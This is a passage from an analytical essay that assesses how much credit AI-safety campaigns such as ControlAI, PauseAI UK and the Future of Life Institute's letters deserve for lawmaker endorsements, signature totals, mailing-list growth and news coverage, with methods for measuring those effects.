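| ControlAI, early 2026 | More than 200 parliamentarians briefed, more than 110 UK supporters | Output |
| ControlAI, early 2026 | Two Lords debates "sparked" | Causal |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2026 | 21 public declarations by UK lawmakers after a briefing | Came afterwards |
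| PauseAI UK, 2026 | Two conferences, a march and an open letter | Output |
| PauseAI UK, 2026 | Early access to Gemini 3 Pro | Came afterwards |

Miotti and colleagues count 21 declarations by lawmakers. A speech, article or major interview qualifies only if the lawmaker explicitly refers to extinction risk from AI or to preventing superintelligence, and only if ControlAI had personally briefed that lawmaker beforehand. The briefing requirement excludes lawmakers whom ControlAI never met, but it doesn't show that the briefings changed what anyone said. lgonza, writing at about the same time, gave the total as 20 and described the statements as "coming from" ControlAI's briefings, which implies that the briefings caused them.

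Miotti and colleagues think that a clear number keeps staff from fooling themselves, since even a recent graduate can try to raise it. It stops people from counting a speech about deepfakes as progress on extinction risk. But an employee could raise the number by briefing lawmakers who were already planning to speak, and the total would not show whether the briefing had made a difference.

### Did the pause letter's goal change?

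Organizers who don't get what they asked for in a letter can still declare success by naming a different goal afterwards. Researchers can check for this by comparing the goals stated at launch with those in later accounts.

In an FAQ dated 31 March 2023, two days after news of the pause letter broke, the Future of Life Institute answered a question about what it expected in six months. It wrote that its "central hope" was for the companies racing each other to pause and work out how to proceed more safely. By September, the companies hadn't paused, but people were certainly discussing whether to slow down. Tegmark was by then telling Albergotti that the "key goal" had been to legitimize a worry that people were afraid to voice, so that they would feel safe having that discussion.

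The case against FLI is weaker than the two quotations suggest. FLI could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and in the FAQ it already looked beyond the pause to the political will that the letter might build. But FLI didn't write there that the letter was meant to make the subject safe to discuss. The closest passage is in an answer about reactions, where FLI wrote that the letter had given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern. So in March FLI presented this as an effect it had noticed, and by September it was calling it the main purpose. Tegmark may well have had that purpose in mind all along, but nobody can tell from the published record.

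Others involved gave different goals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in FLI's September release that the point was to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded. Aguirre told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that the coming British summit was now the best chance of "slowing down" AI development, which Axios called a subtle reframing of the six-month pause. In the review half a year later, Aguirre conceded that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. He returned to the letter's original demands for shared safety protocols, outside audits and legal liability, which he described as more urgent than ever.

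The invitations sent to signatories before the launch could settle the matter, because they probably explained what the letter was for. According to FLI's FAQ, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI non-profits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first heard about it when asked to sign. Some of them must still have their invitations.

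ControlAI has also changed its measure of success, but to a harder one. It first counted lawmakers who signed its statement and later added public declarations. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised its current strategy, admitted that ControlAI's first work on superintelligence, which used traditional methods, had unclear results, and that it was hard to know how much ControlAI had contributed to events at the time. After that work, ControlAI switched to briefing lawmakers directly. The essay argues that this newer method works, so the admission did little to weaken ControlAI's case.

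### Reasons to claim too much

In their request for funds, Miotti and colleagues estimate that a yearly budget of $50 million would give ControlAI roughly a 10% chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence, and that around $500 million would raise this to about 30%. They say these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. Their argument relies heavily on the British results, which they expect to repeat in most other large democracies, so it matters a lot whether the campaign caused those results, as a word like "sparked" implies.

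Small groups feel the same pressure. PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year to run, and when it reviewed its first year, it had funding only until the end of June 2026. A group in that position is unlikely to dwell on the possibility that its letter to Google made no difference.

Organizers also need to keep volunteers busy. ControlAI tells visitors to its home page that lawmakers back its campaign "in part" because thousands of people like them have written in, although lgonza attributes only about 5 to 10 of the 125 sign-ups to these emails. The wording is accurate but flatters the reader. A donor who added up different groups' achievements could also easily count the same speech twice. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, cites MPs' calls for a prohibition during debates in December 2025 as a sign that its message was spreading. The Westminster Hall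 debate that PauseAI UK proposed, and for which it drafted some of the speeches, took place in the same month.

Organizers may also understate their influence to protect their relationships with politicians. An MP who has given a speech on superintelligence won't want a campaign group to announce that it supplied the words. When political scientists compared American lobbyists' accounts of their own success with those of others on the same side, they found that many lobbyists overrated themselves, especially the better-paid ones based in Washington, while lobbyists for public interest groups tended to underrate themselves. AI campaigners are closer to the public interest groups, though those seeking $50 million a year may be an exception. It makes sense to discount organizers' claims, but it isn't clear by how much.

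### What insiders can know

The people who held the meetings know things that outsiders can't reconstruct. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians ControlAI had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of ChatGPT. This gives a rough picture of their views before the briefing, which most claims about influence lack. If a peer who has never heard of superintelligence listens for 45 minutes and then signs a statement about it, the briefing is by far the most likely reason.

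García Martínez also warns against trusting what lawmakers say about the meeting, because they are polite and won't tell a visitor that the briefing wasted their time. ControlAI therefore looks for actions that require some commitment, such as signing, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event in Parliament. This is a sensible rule, and an outsider interviewing the same lawmakers afterwards would need it too.

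Early forecasts are another kind of evidence from inside the campaigns. According to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the staffers and MPs who first saw ControlAI's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers then signed, which people who know Parliament well had thought unlikely. But these people did not predict whether lawmakers would come to share the concern without ControlAI.

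That difference limits what the 125 signatures can prove. Nobody would have signed ControlAI's statement if ControlAI hadn't written it, so ControlAI can claim full credit for the signatures. But a donor needs to know whether the signatories now think, speak or vote differently than they would have without the campaign, and an organizer who sees a lawmaker for 45 minutes doesn't know what else that lawmaker read or heard. García Martínez expects two outside influences to become more important: the growing visibility of AI's harms, especially deepfakes, and the speed of AI development.

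Organizers sometimes provide good evidence about other organizations' campaigns. The evidence Alfour cites most often in meetings is the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, and Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI write that it has greatly helped them. ControlAI has no particular reason to flatter the Center for AI Safety, so this is better evidence of the statement's usefulness than the center's own account would be. Miotti and colleagues also report that most lawmakers they met had never heard of the statement. Its 350 or so famous signatories had therefore persuaded few of these lawmakers directly, but they gave another organization evidence to cite.

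Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, argued that evaluating advocacy takes trained judgement rather than a scientific method, because political change is abrupt and an effort that seems to be failing can suddenly succeed. This supports giving weight to people with inside knowledge, but someone who knows Parliament well and doesn't work for the campaign would be a better judge than its organizers.

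### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

The most thorough attempt to judge ControlAI's record so far is a 2026 study by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that trains volunteers to lobby lawmakers. They disclose at the top of the study that Torchbearer collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. To offset this conflict of interest, they published the assessment openly and asked for criticism.

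Torchbearer Community has ties to ControlAI. It teaches its volunteers ControlAI's method, and its website lists 140,000 messages to lawmakers, sent "along with ControlAI", among the things it has built. Much of the study's information about ControlAI came from ControlAI's report, website and staff. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and to their credit, the two researchers published enough of them for others to redo the sums.

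The researchers compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that had sought public commitments, mostly from lawmakers. Four of the eight matter most here:

- Zero Hour has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020.
- The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the EU.
- The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, wanted a binding climate law and got one in 2008.
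- The Net Zero Scrutiny Group is a set of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters against climate targets.

lgonza reports that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, a pace that only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched. It had about three staff working on the British Parliament, so it recruited about 31 a year for each of them. The study rates this as among the most efficient results in the set, and adds that ControlAI began without any of six advantages that other campaigns enjoyed, including well-connected founders and celebrity backers.

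It is hard to see ControlAI as having started with nothing. It had no celebrities of its own, but its staff went into meetings with a list that included Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and the heads of the leading AI companies. García Martínez recommends handing lawmakers the list early because it makes the claim of extinction risk credible when it comes from a stranger.

### The ranking, recalculated

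The table uses lgonza's figures for signatories, duration and staff. The ranges reflect the uncertainty in lgonza's staffing estimates. lgonza describes ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters as almost equally split between the two Houses, which implies about 46 MPs.

| Campaign | Sign-ups | Per month | Per month for each parliamentary staff member | Per month for each member of total staff | MPs only, per month |
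| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 7.8 | 2.6 | 0.5–0.9 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 in 12 months | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 | 1.2–1.8 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | 412 in 42 months | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Zero Hour | 246 in about 66 months | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | 50 in about 36 months | 1.4 | 0.7–2.8 | no staff | 1.4 |

The Big Ask signed up MPs about a quarter faster than ControlAI. Its lead is probably larger, because that rate counts all 42 months from its launch to the day the Climate Change Act became law. Its 412 signatures were on an early day motion, a parliamentary motion that MPs sign to show support and that lapses when the session ends. If all the MPs had signed by the time the government announced the bill, 18 months after the launch, the rate would be about 23 a month.

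ControlAI does much better per parliamentary staff member, easily beating the Big Ask, but it isn't clearly ahead of Zero Hour. lgonza estimates that Zero Hour has one or two people on this work, which means between 1.9 and 3.7 sign-ups a month per person. If Zero Hour has fewer than about 1.4 people on it, it is more efficient than ControlAI. The study's claim that ControlAI produced more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour therefore depends on where in the estimated range Zero Hour's staffing falls.

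If we divide by total staff instead, the People's Pledge ranks first, at about twice ControlAI's rate. This measure disadvantages ControlAI, since some of its 9 to 15 employees were working on media or other countries. But it is still relevant, because García Martínez took ControlAI's own opinion poll and press cuttings to meetings, and someone had to produce the poll.

The largest change comes from counting only MPs, who have more power than peers or members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI then recruits 2.9 MPs a month, the same as Zero Hour and well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. This is also a little unfair to ControlAI, which gave more than half of its introductory briefings to people who weren't MPs.

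The sign-up rate also depends on the starting date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but according to García Martínez, ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024 and did so systematically from November. Counting from November gives about 18 months and 6.9 sign-ups a month, and counting from September gives 20 months and about 6.3 a month. Both rates are slightly lower than that of the People's Pledge.

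A single average also hides a slowdown in ControlAI's growth. The campaign had more than 110 supporters by the end of January 2026 and 125 on 5 May, so it added at most about five a month. Alfour had written early in the year that things would only snowball from there. The most likely explanation is that the easiest lawmakers to persuade had already signed, and that staff had moved on to debates, amendments and other countries. Zero Hour may also have started quickly, but its average covers more than five years. A fair test would compare each campaign's first 16 months.

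The percentage of lawmakers who signed also looks too high. lgonza puts it at 8.9% of all UK parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. But the House of Commons has 650 seats, the three devolved legislatures had 279 in early May 2026, and the House of Lords has more than 700 members, so the total should be above 1,600. The 8.9% figure seems to include devolved lawmakers among the signatories but not in the total. Adding them to the total brings the share below 8%, which is still a lot for an organization that started with no contacts in Parliament.

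### Well-known successes as comparators

lgonza describes all eight comparators as well known and relatively successful. In one way this makes the test harder for ControlAI, which has to keep up with campaigns that people still remember. If the researchers had drawn campaigns at random, most would probably have recruited hardly any lawmakers, and ControlAI would have looked better.

In other ways, the comparison set makes the test easier for ControlAI. Results UK, a development charity, and the Conservative Environment Network have built up their members over 40 and 15 years respectively. Neither was trying to collect names quickly, so ControlAI was almost certain to be faster. The speed ranking also leaves out the fastest campaign in the set, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's, because it recruited councillors. It signed up 1,152 of them in two months.

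The study's stated purpose is to find rough base rates for how fast parliamentary coalitions form. It lists only successes, so it can't provide those rates, and a donor can't use it to estimate how likely the next campaign is to do as well as ControlAI.

A better comparison would be with another group working on the same issue in the same country at the same time. lgonza left out PauseAI UK, which got more than 60 politicians to sign its letter to DeepMind in 2025 on a budget of around £100,000 a year. If two groups with different methods could both sign up dozens of politicians in the same year, ControlAI's result may be due partly to lawmakers being ready to listen and only partly to its skill at briefing them. This comparison would also be imperfect, because the two letters asked for different things.

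lgonza does offer an argument about the counterfactual. Lawmakers have made such strong public statements about extinction risk only in Britain, where ControlAI did most of its work, so ControlAI must have been the major contributor. There is something to this. But Britain also hosted the first AI Safety Summit, has a government institute that tests AI models, and is home to Google DeepMind and to PauseAI's largest protests. A second country would help a good deal, especially one that ControlAI had picked at random.

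### How much a signature commits a lawmaker to

Signing an early day motion requires almost nothing of an MP. lgonza rates the Big Ask's request as moderate to high overall, the People's Pledge's as moderate and ControlAI's as high, and treats the difference as a reason to value ControlAI's signatures more. ControlAI overtakes the Big Ask in the ranking by speed if a signature on an early day motion is worth less than about 80% of one on ControlAI's statement, which most people would probably accept.

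The rating against the People's Pledge is more doubtful. Its supporters backed an in/out referendum on the EU, an issue that split the Conservative Party, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for one in October 2011. ControlAI's signatories asked only for regulation that the government had already promised, although the statement's warning about superintelligence was unusual for an MP to endorse in 2025. If a signature for the People's Pledge was worth even 8% more than one for ControlAI, the People's Pledge was faster.

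Another measure is what signatories did next. A critic commenting on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters at the time and looked up five of them at random. Only one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For some of the others the critic found nothing about AI, and for the rest only comments on subjects such as deepfakes or the climate impact of data centres. The critic also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed an early day motion about the dangers of chatbots that month, and concluded that it isn't very hard to find 35 MPs who dislike AI. Five MPs is a tiny sample, and a web search misses what people say in committee or in private. ControlAI could answer the objection by publishing what each signatory said about AI in Parliament in the year before signing and the year after.

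### The "1 in 2" conversion rate

ControlAI often states that about half the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. lgonza gives the exact figure as 48.5%, excluding lawmakers who already supported the campaign before their briefing and those who signed without one. These exclusions are sensible for measuring how well a briefing works on the people who attend it.

Lawmakers choose whether to attend these meetings, and one who agrees to spend 45 minutes discussing the dangers of AI with an unknown group is already more interested than one who deletes the invitation. At the start, García Martínez looked for parliamentarians with an interest in the subject. Andrea wrote that ControlAI began with cold outreach to all lawmakers. If it did approach everyone, fewer than 8% of those approached have signed.

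The rate has also risen. In May 2025, after about 70 briefings, García Martínez put it at one in three. lgonza counts more than 160 meetings by May 2026, so if both rates are running totals with the same definition, ControlAI must have won over roughly three in five of the people it met after the first 70 briefings. The briefings may have got better with practice. García Martínez's explanation is that once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began introducing colleagues. People who come on a friend's recommendation are easier to persuade. The news about AI was also getting more alarming.

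The same figures suggest that many supporters did not need a briefing. A conversion rate of 48.5% over 160 meetings gives about 78 sign-ups, so around 47 of the 125 supporters probably signed without a meeting or before it began. Some of them will have signed because a colleague had. ControlAI is still responsible for those sign-ups in a sense, but they make it harder to credit the whole total to briefing people one at a time, the method the study recommends to donors.

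Miotti and colleagues want to hire about 18 people to brief every member of the US Congress within three to six months. Half of the British lawmakers who accepted a meeting signed, but a plan to meet everyone has to include those who didn't answer the first five emails, and the share of them who would sign is unknown. In the United States, ControlAI's staff had met 18 members of Congress in person and briefed more than 90 congressional offices, and Miotti and colleagues admit that they might end up talking largely to staffers.

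## Signature counts, mailing lists and messages sent

ControlAI's 125 supporters are named politicians, so anyone can look up what each of them has said about AI, which nobody can do for 31,810 members of the public. A public total depends on how many people saw the form, what share of them signed, and what share of the entries passed the organizer's checks, but campaigns publish only the total. A letter will collect 100,000 signatures if a million people see it and one in ten signs, or if ten million see it and one in a hundred signs. Totals also rarely go down, because someone who signed the pause letter in 2023 and has since changed their mind still counts unless they ask to be removed.

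### False names on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed the pause letter to journalists under embargo, but people shared it on social media before the launch, and pranksters began adding names. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell found Sam Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's entry made it look as if he wanted his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gorrell that both entries were fake, and that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared the next day.

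In the discussion under *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* on the forum LessWrong, readers noticed an entry for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China" and learned that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, hadn't signed either. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'*. One LessWrong commenter suggested emailing the famous signatories before publishing their names, and thought this would delay those names by 6 to 48 hours.

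The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped displaying new names while its staff caught up. In its FAQ, FLI admitted that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names. It assured readers that everyone at the top of the list was genuine but gave no such assurance about the rest, so the total was much less reliable than the famous names.

The early totals are hard to reconcile. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March 2023. In an FAQ with the same date, FLI claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, about 3,300 people in those two groups alone. FLI kept updating the FAQ, so its figure may be later, or it may include names not yet displayed. Within two months, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the total at over 50,000. The letter's page now shows 31,810. The most natural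 guess is that the 50,000 were forms submitted and the 31,810 are names that passed the checks, in which case FLI rejected more than a third of the entries.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that every published name on an older letter goes through email verification, a filter for spam and duplicates, and staff review. FLI reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly said that they signed. These checks will catch most bots, but not someone who signs twice with different email addresses and slightly different names.

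The Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō in its total for the 2025 superintelligence statement, which is another way people could be counted twice. The forum user plex noted on launch day that Ekō's version seemed to check signers less. But even if all 5,000 had also signed on FLI's own site, only 7% of the 71,390 total would be duplicates.

### Reading a growth curve

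The 2025 statement gained signatures fastest just after its launch. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) covered the launch with photographs of Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, and by that evening FLI was reporting more than 15,000 signatures. The total was almost 65,000 at the end of October, an average of about 5,500 a day after the launch. It grew by roughly 1,900 a day over the next month or so, passing 120,000, and then by fewer than 100 a day until June, when it reached 134,015.

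The two final totals, 134,015 on FLI's list of letters and 71,390 on the statement's own site, probably began to diverge in November. The October figure is consistent with both, but the November figure is consistent only with the larger one. Perhaps FLI began adding another partner's signatures that month and the statement's site never included them.

A burst of signatures followed by a long decline suggests that people signed because they saw the news, and that few of them recruited others. In *The Message or the Messenger?*, Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish growth through news from growth through recruitment, using petitions on the Obama White House's website, We the People. They had the time of every signature on 3,682 petitions (24.5 million signatures) but no record of who had shared a petition with whom, so they inferred how each petition spread from the shape of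 its signature curve.

Their main measure, the exceed ratio, starts from the peaks, meaning days with more signatures than the day before and the day after. For each peak, they subtracted the larger of the two neighbouring days, then added up these differences and divided by the petition's total:

E = Σ (S(i) − max[S(i−1), S(i+1)]) / total signatures

Suppose a petition collects 100, 900, 200, 150, 250 and 100 signatures over six days. The peaks are days two and five, which exceed the higher of their neighbouring days by 700 and 100, so E, the total excess divided by all signatures, is 800/1,700, or 0.47. Another petition with the same total collects 100, 300, 450, 400, 300 and 150. Its only peak exceeds the higher neighbouring day by 50, so E is 0.03. The first petition looks as if it was spread by a television programme or a celebrity's post, and the second by people passing it on to their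 friends.

Of the petitions, 59 (1.6%) got enough signatures for a White House review, which at first required 25,000 within 30 days and later 100,000. These successful petitions relied less on sudden bursts of signatures, with an average exceed ratio of 0.152, against 0.224 for the others. Of the successful petitions, 68% gained more signatures on their second day than on their first, compared with 38% of the rest.

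The second-day test that Chan and colleagues suggest using is a weak early sign of success. By their figures, about 40 successful petitions and 1,380 unsuccessful ones grew on the second day, so a petition that passes the test has only about a 3% chance of succeeding. Small petitions have bumpier curves because their daily numbers are small, which would raise their exceed ratios even if they spread in the same way as large ones.

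Researchers found that signing slowed once a petition had reached 100,000 signatures or passed its 30-day deadline. People apparently responded to the signature count and the deadline as well as the text. Displaying a target may therefore add signatures unrelated to how strongly people feel about AI.

Nobody outside FLI can apply the second-day test to the superintelligence statement, because FLI published its total only occasionally. For others to apply it, FLI would need to publish daily signature counts, which its form must already record.

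### The same demand with 63 signatures

*Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, Woolley's petition on the UK Parliament's website, made nearly the same demand as FLI's statement. It asked the government to seek a global agreement banning superintelligence and to work towards a safe path for advanced AI. While still open, with a closing date of 20 September 2026, it had 63 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response.

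Earlier British petitions did little better. A 2023 petition for a global moratorium on AI development because of extinction risk closed with 145 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*. The UK Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, which quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction, got 85. A petition against AI-made images, video and audio had far more, with 12,341 signatures listed in Parallel Parliament's *Full ban on use of AI applications in the United Kingdom*.

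The 63 signatures on Woolley's petition are very weak evidence that hardly anyone in Britain wants a ban on superintelligence, and FLI's 134,015 are only slightly better evidence of a mass movement for one. FLI had famous signatories and coverage by the Associated Press, Fox and the Guardian, while Woolley probably had no large organization behind the petition. If one in five of ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers had signed it, the government would have had to respond.

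### What early signatories of the pause letter believed

Even a clean list doesn't show that its signatories agree with one another. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 people.

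Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories they studied had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and that a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. These signatories were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs, and a few companies gaining too much power. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. James Koppel, who was mainly worried about extinction, thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

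They did agree that AI development was going too fast. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

The study was coursework and admits to an "exceptionally small sample size" and "unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of the people emailed contributed, and MIT was overrepresented. FLI had also approached many of the early signatories personally, whereas most of the 31,810 signed after the letter was in the news. These later signatories may have been more frightened of extinction than the professors were, or may have signed because they liked Elon Musk. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all signatories feared extinction. The study does show, even without a representative sample, that a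 good number of the experts whose names gave the letter its authority rejected much of its argument.

The signature total supports a claim like "tens of thousands of people wanted AI development to slow down", but not "tens of thousands of people feared extinction". The Center for AI Safety's statement has less of this problem because its single sentence gives signers less to disagree with.

### Did the 2025 statement enlarge FLI's mailing list?

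A petition's most direct effect is a mailing list. People who sign and agree to receive emails can later be asked to do something else, and the organizer's software can record each step.

FLI puts a rounded subscriber count at the top of each newsletter. The last edition before the superintelligence statement was *AI at the Vatican*, and the first after it was *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The table also includes three later editions: *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), *Pope Leo XIV on AI* and *Dangerously close*.

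| Edition | Subscribers | Signatures on the statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 44,000+ | Not yet launched |
| October 2025 | 60,000+ | Almost 65,000 |
| November 2025 | 65,000+ | 120,000+ |
| May 2026 | 70,000+ | 134,015 in June |
| August 2026 | 50,000+ | 134,015 or 71,390 |

FLI's mailing list grew by about 16,000 subscribers, or 36%, in October, when the statement launched. This is the best evidence in FLI's published figures that the statement had an effect, since nothing else in that month's newsletter is likely to have attracted so many people. If all the new subscribers were signatories, about a quarter of those who signed in October joined the list. In November the statement gained another 55,000 signatures but the list grew by only about 5,000, possibly because many of those signatures came through a partner's form that probably didn't offer FLI's newsletter.

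FLI's mailing list then lost some 20,000 subscribers between May and August 2026. They may have unsubscribed, or FLI may have deleted the addresses of people who never opened an email. If most of them had joined in October, the statement's lasting effect on the list was small. In November 2026, FLI's newsletter page still listed "40,000+ subscribers", while the footer of other pages on its website gave 70,000+.

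### ControlAI's messages to lawmakers

About a quarter of the 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list live in the UK and the rest in the US. They can't have joined by signing its statement, which is for lawmakers only. Some presumably joined after watching one of the 14 videos that ControlAI published with content creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them.

By January 2026, over 30,000 people in the two countries had used ControlAI's tools to send their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages, according to Andrea. That is about five messages each. An American can send three messages at once by writing to both senators and their representative. The number of people is therefore the better measure of support, while the number of messages is closer to the workload of congressional offices.

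lgonza credits 5 to 10 sign-ups, or 4 to 8% of ControlAI's total, to emails from the public. British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, so this is at best one sign-up for every 1,000 emails. lgonza doesn't explain the basis for the estimate. It could be too high, because an MP who signed after receiving twenty emails may also have talked to a colleague who had already signed. Emails may also have persuaded some MPs to accept a briefing, and the estimate would miss them if it counts only those who signed "from these emails alone". lgonza also notes that the emailing only really grew in the second half of 2025, too late to explain most of the sign-ups.

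Still, an organization that reports gaining perhaps five supporters from over 10,000 emails isn't exaggerating the emails' effect. Few campaigns publish such modest results.

### Finding the petition's own share

Organizers could measure much of this themselves at little expense. The simplest tool is a source code, a short tag in a link that records where a visitor came from. If the links in a petition, a YouTube video and an advertisement have different tags, the organizer can see how many subscribers came through each. Source codes miss people who hear about a letter on the radio and look up the organization later. They also count people who would have subscribed without the petition.

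Randomly withholding an appeal from some subscribers makes it possible to estimate how many people wrote because of it. Suppose ControlAI asks all but a random 20,000 of its 200,000 subscribers to write to their lawmakers. Within two weeks, 3% of those who got the appeal have written, and so have 0.5% of those who didn't. The appeal then caused the difference of 2.5 percentage points, or 4,500 of the 5,400 recipients who wrote. With groups this large, the margin of error on that difference is only about 0.13 points.

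Testing whether the messages persuade lawmakers is much harder. ControlAI could choose half of the UK's 650 constituencies at random and send its appeal only there. About 7% of MPs have signed its statement. If emails in every constituency would win over 10 more MPs, the share of MPs signing would differ between the two halves by about 1.5 percentage points, but chance would often produce a gap of 2 points. To detect an effect that small, ControlAI would have to combine results from several parliaments or measure something more common than a signature, such as whether the MP's office replies.

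Unsubscribe rates show how much of a mailing list's growth lasts. An organizer can count how many of the people who joined through a petition in a given month still open emails a year later, then do the same for people who joined in other ways. The organizer can then use the cost of paid recruitment to estimate what the lasting growth is worth. If, hypothetically, advertising costs $3 per lasting subscriber and a petition brings in 10,000 of them, the petition's effect on the list is worth about $30,000, the cost of replacing those subscribers through advertising. The petition may be worth far more for other reasons, but list growth alone doesn't justify spending more than that.

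FLI and ControlAI both publish the size of their mailing lists. ControlAI also publishes the number of messages sent, the number of people who sent them and, through lgonza, the British share and the email estimate. Neither seems to publish where its subscribers came from, how many have left, what it costs to gain a new one, or the results of any test that withheld an appeal from some subscribers. FLI could settle the main question about October 2025 by counting how many of its roughly 16,000 new subscribers joined through the statement's form and how many of those are still on the list.

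## News coverage and what people feel able to say

Most people who heard about the pause letter read about it in the news and never visited the Future of Life Institute's website, so they don't appear in its signature total or mailing list. Newspaper archives record the date of every article, so coverage is one of the few effects that outsiders can measure without the organizer's help.

### Building an event study

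The analyst first chooses what to count. Articles about AI in general are plentiful, but a product launch or a lawsuit can raise their number as easily as a letter can. Articles that mention human extinction are closer to the campaigns' subject but much rarer, so their weekly number varies a lot by chance. Internet searches reflect what readers were curious about rather than what editors chose to print, but Google publishes them only as an index relative to the busiest period, which doesn't show how many people searched.

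Measurements of news coverage also depend on the search term. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 and found over 2,000 English articles since 2005 that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". But the Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't contain that phrase. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said they wrote "risk of extinction" because "existential risk" can mean different things to different people, according to an extract on The Living Library, a site that collects articles. Nerlich's search would miss a newspaper report that quoted only the statement, so an analyst who relied on it would underestimate the statement's effect.

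Next, the analyst fits a trend to the weeks before the event and extends it forward. Nerlich saw coverage rising from about 2017, so comparing April 2023 with the average of earlier years would credit the letter with growth that was already under way. The excess is the number of articles printed minus the number the trend predicts. Tracking it from week to week shows how quickly it decays. Finally, the analyst repeats the calculation for placebo dates, on which nobody published a letter, to see how often ordinary news produces an excess of the same size.

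### Adding GPT-4 to the model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of newspapers prints 42 articles on the dangers of AI in week 1, and that the weekly count then rises by two each week, reaching 60 in week 10. OpenAI releases GPT-4 at the start of week 11, and a letter comes out at the start of week 13.

| Week | Trend predicts | Articles printed | Excess | Due to GPT-4 | Left for the letter |
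| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 (GPT-4) | 62 | 102 | 40 | 40 | |
| 12 | 64 | 94 | 30 | 30 | |
| 13 (letter) | 66 | 146 | 80 | 23 | 57 |
| 14 | 68 | 118 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 15 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| 16 | 72 | 92 | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Crediting the letter with all 180 extra articles in weeks 13 to 16 would ignore the effect of GPT-4, because coverage was already 30 articles above the trend in the week before the letter. The fifth column is calculated by assuming that the extra coverage of GPT-4 kept shrinking by a quarter each week, as it had between weeks 11 and 12. On that assumption, GPT-4 accounts for 62 of the 180 articles and the letter for the other 118, and the extra coverage attributed to the letter falls by roughly two-fifths a week.

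The result depends heavily on that assumption. If GPT-4 had raised coverage by a steady 30 articles a week, because reporters kept finding new uses and abuses to write about, it would account for 120 of the 180. The letter's effect would then be a net 60 articles, with 70 extra in the first two weeks, none in the third and a shortfall of 10 in the fourth. The data can't show which assumption is right, because only two weekly figures fall between the two events and either curve could fit them. Daily counts would provide 15 figures for the real gap in March 2023, which is better but still not many. An analyst could also estimate how quickly coverage fades from other model releases that no letter followed, though few of them drew as much notice as GPT-4.

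Subtraction also assumes that the effects of the pause letter and GPT-4 are additive. The letter named GPT-4 in its demand, so many articles about one also discussed the other, and the letter may have kept GPT-4 in the news for longer.

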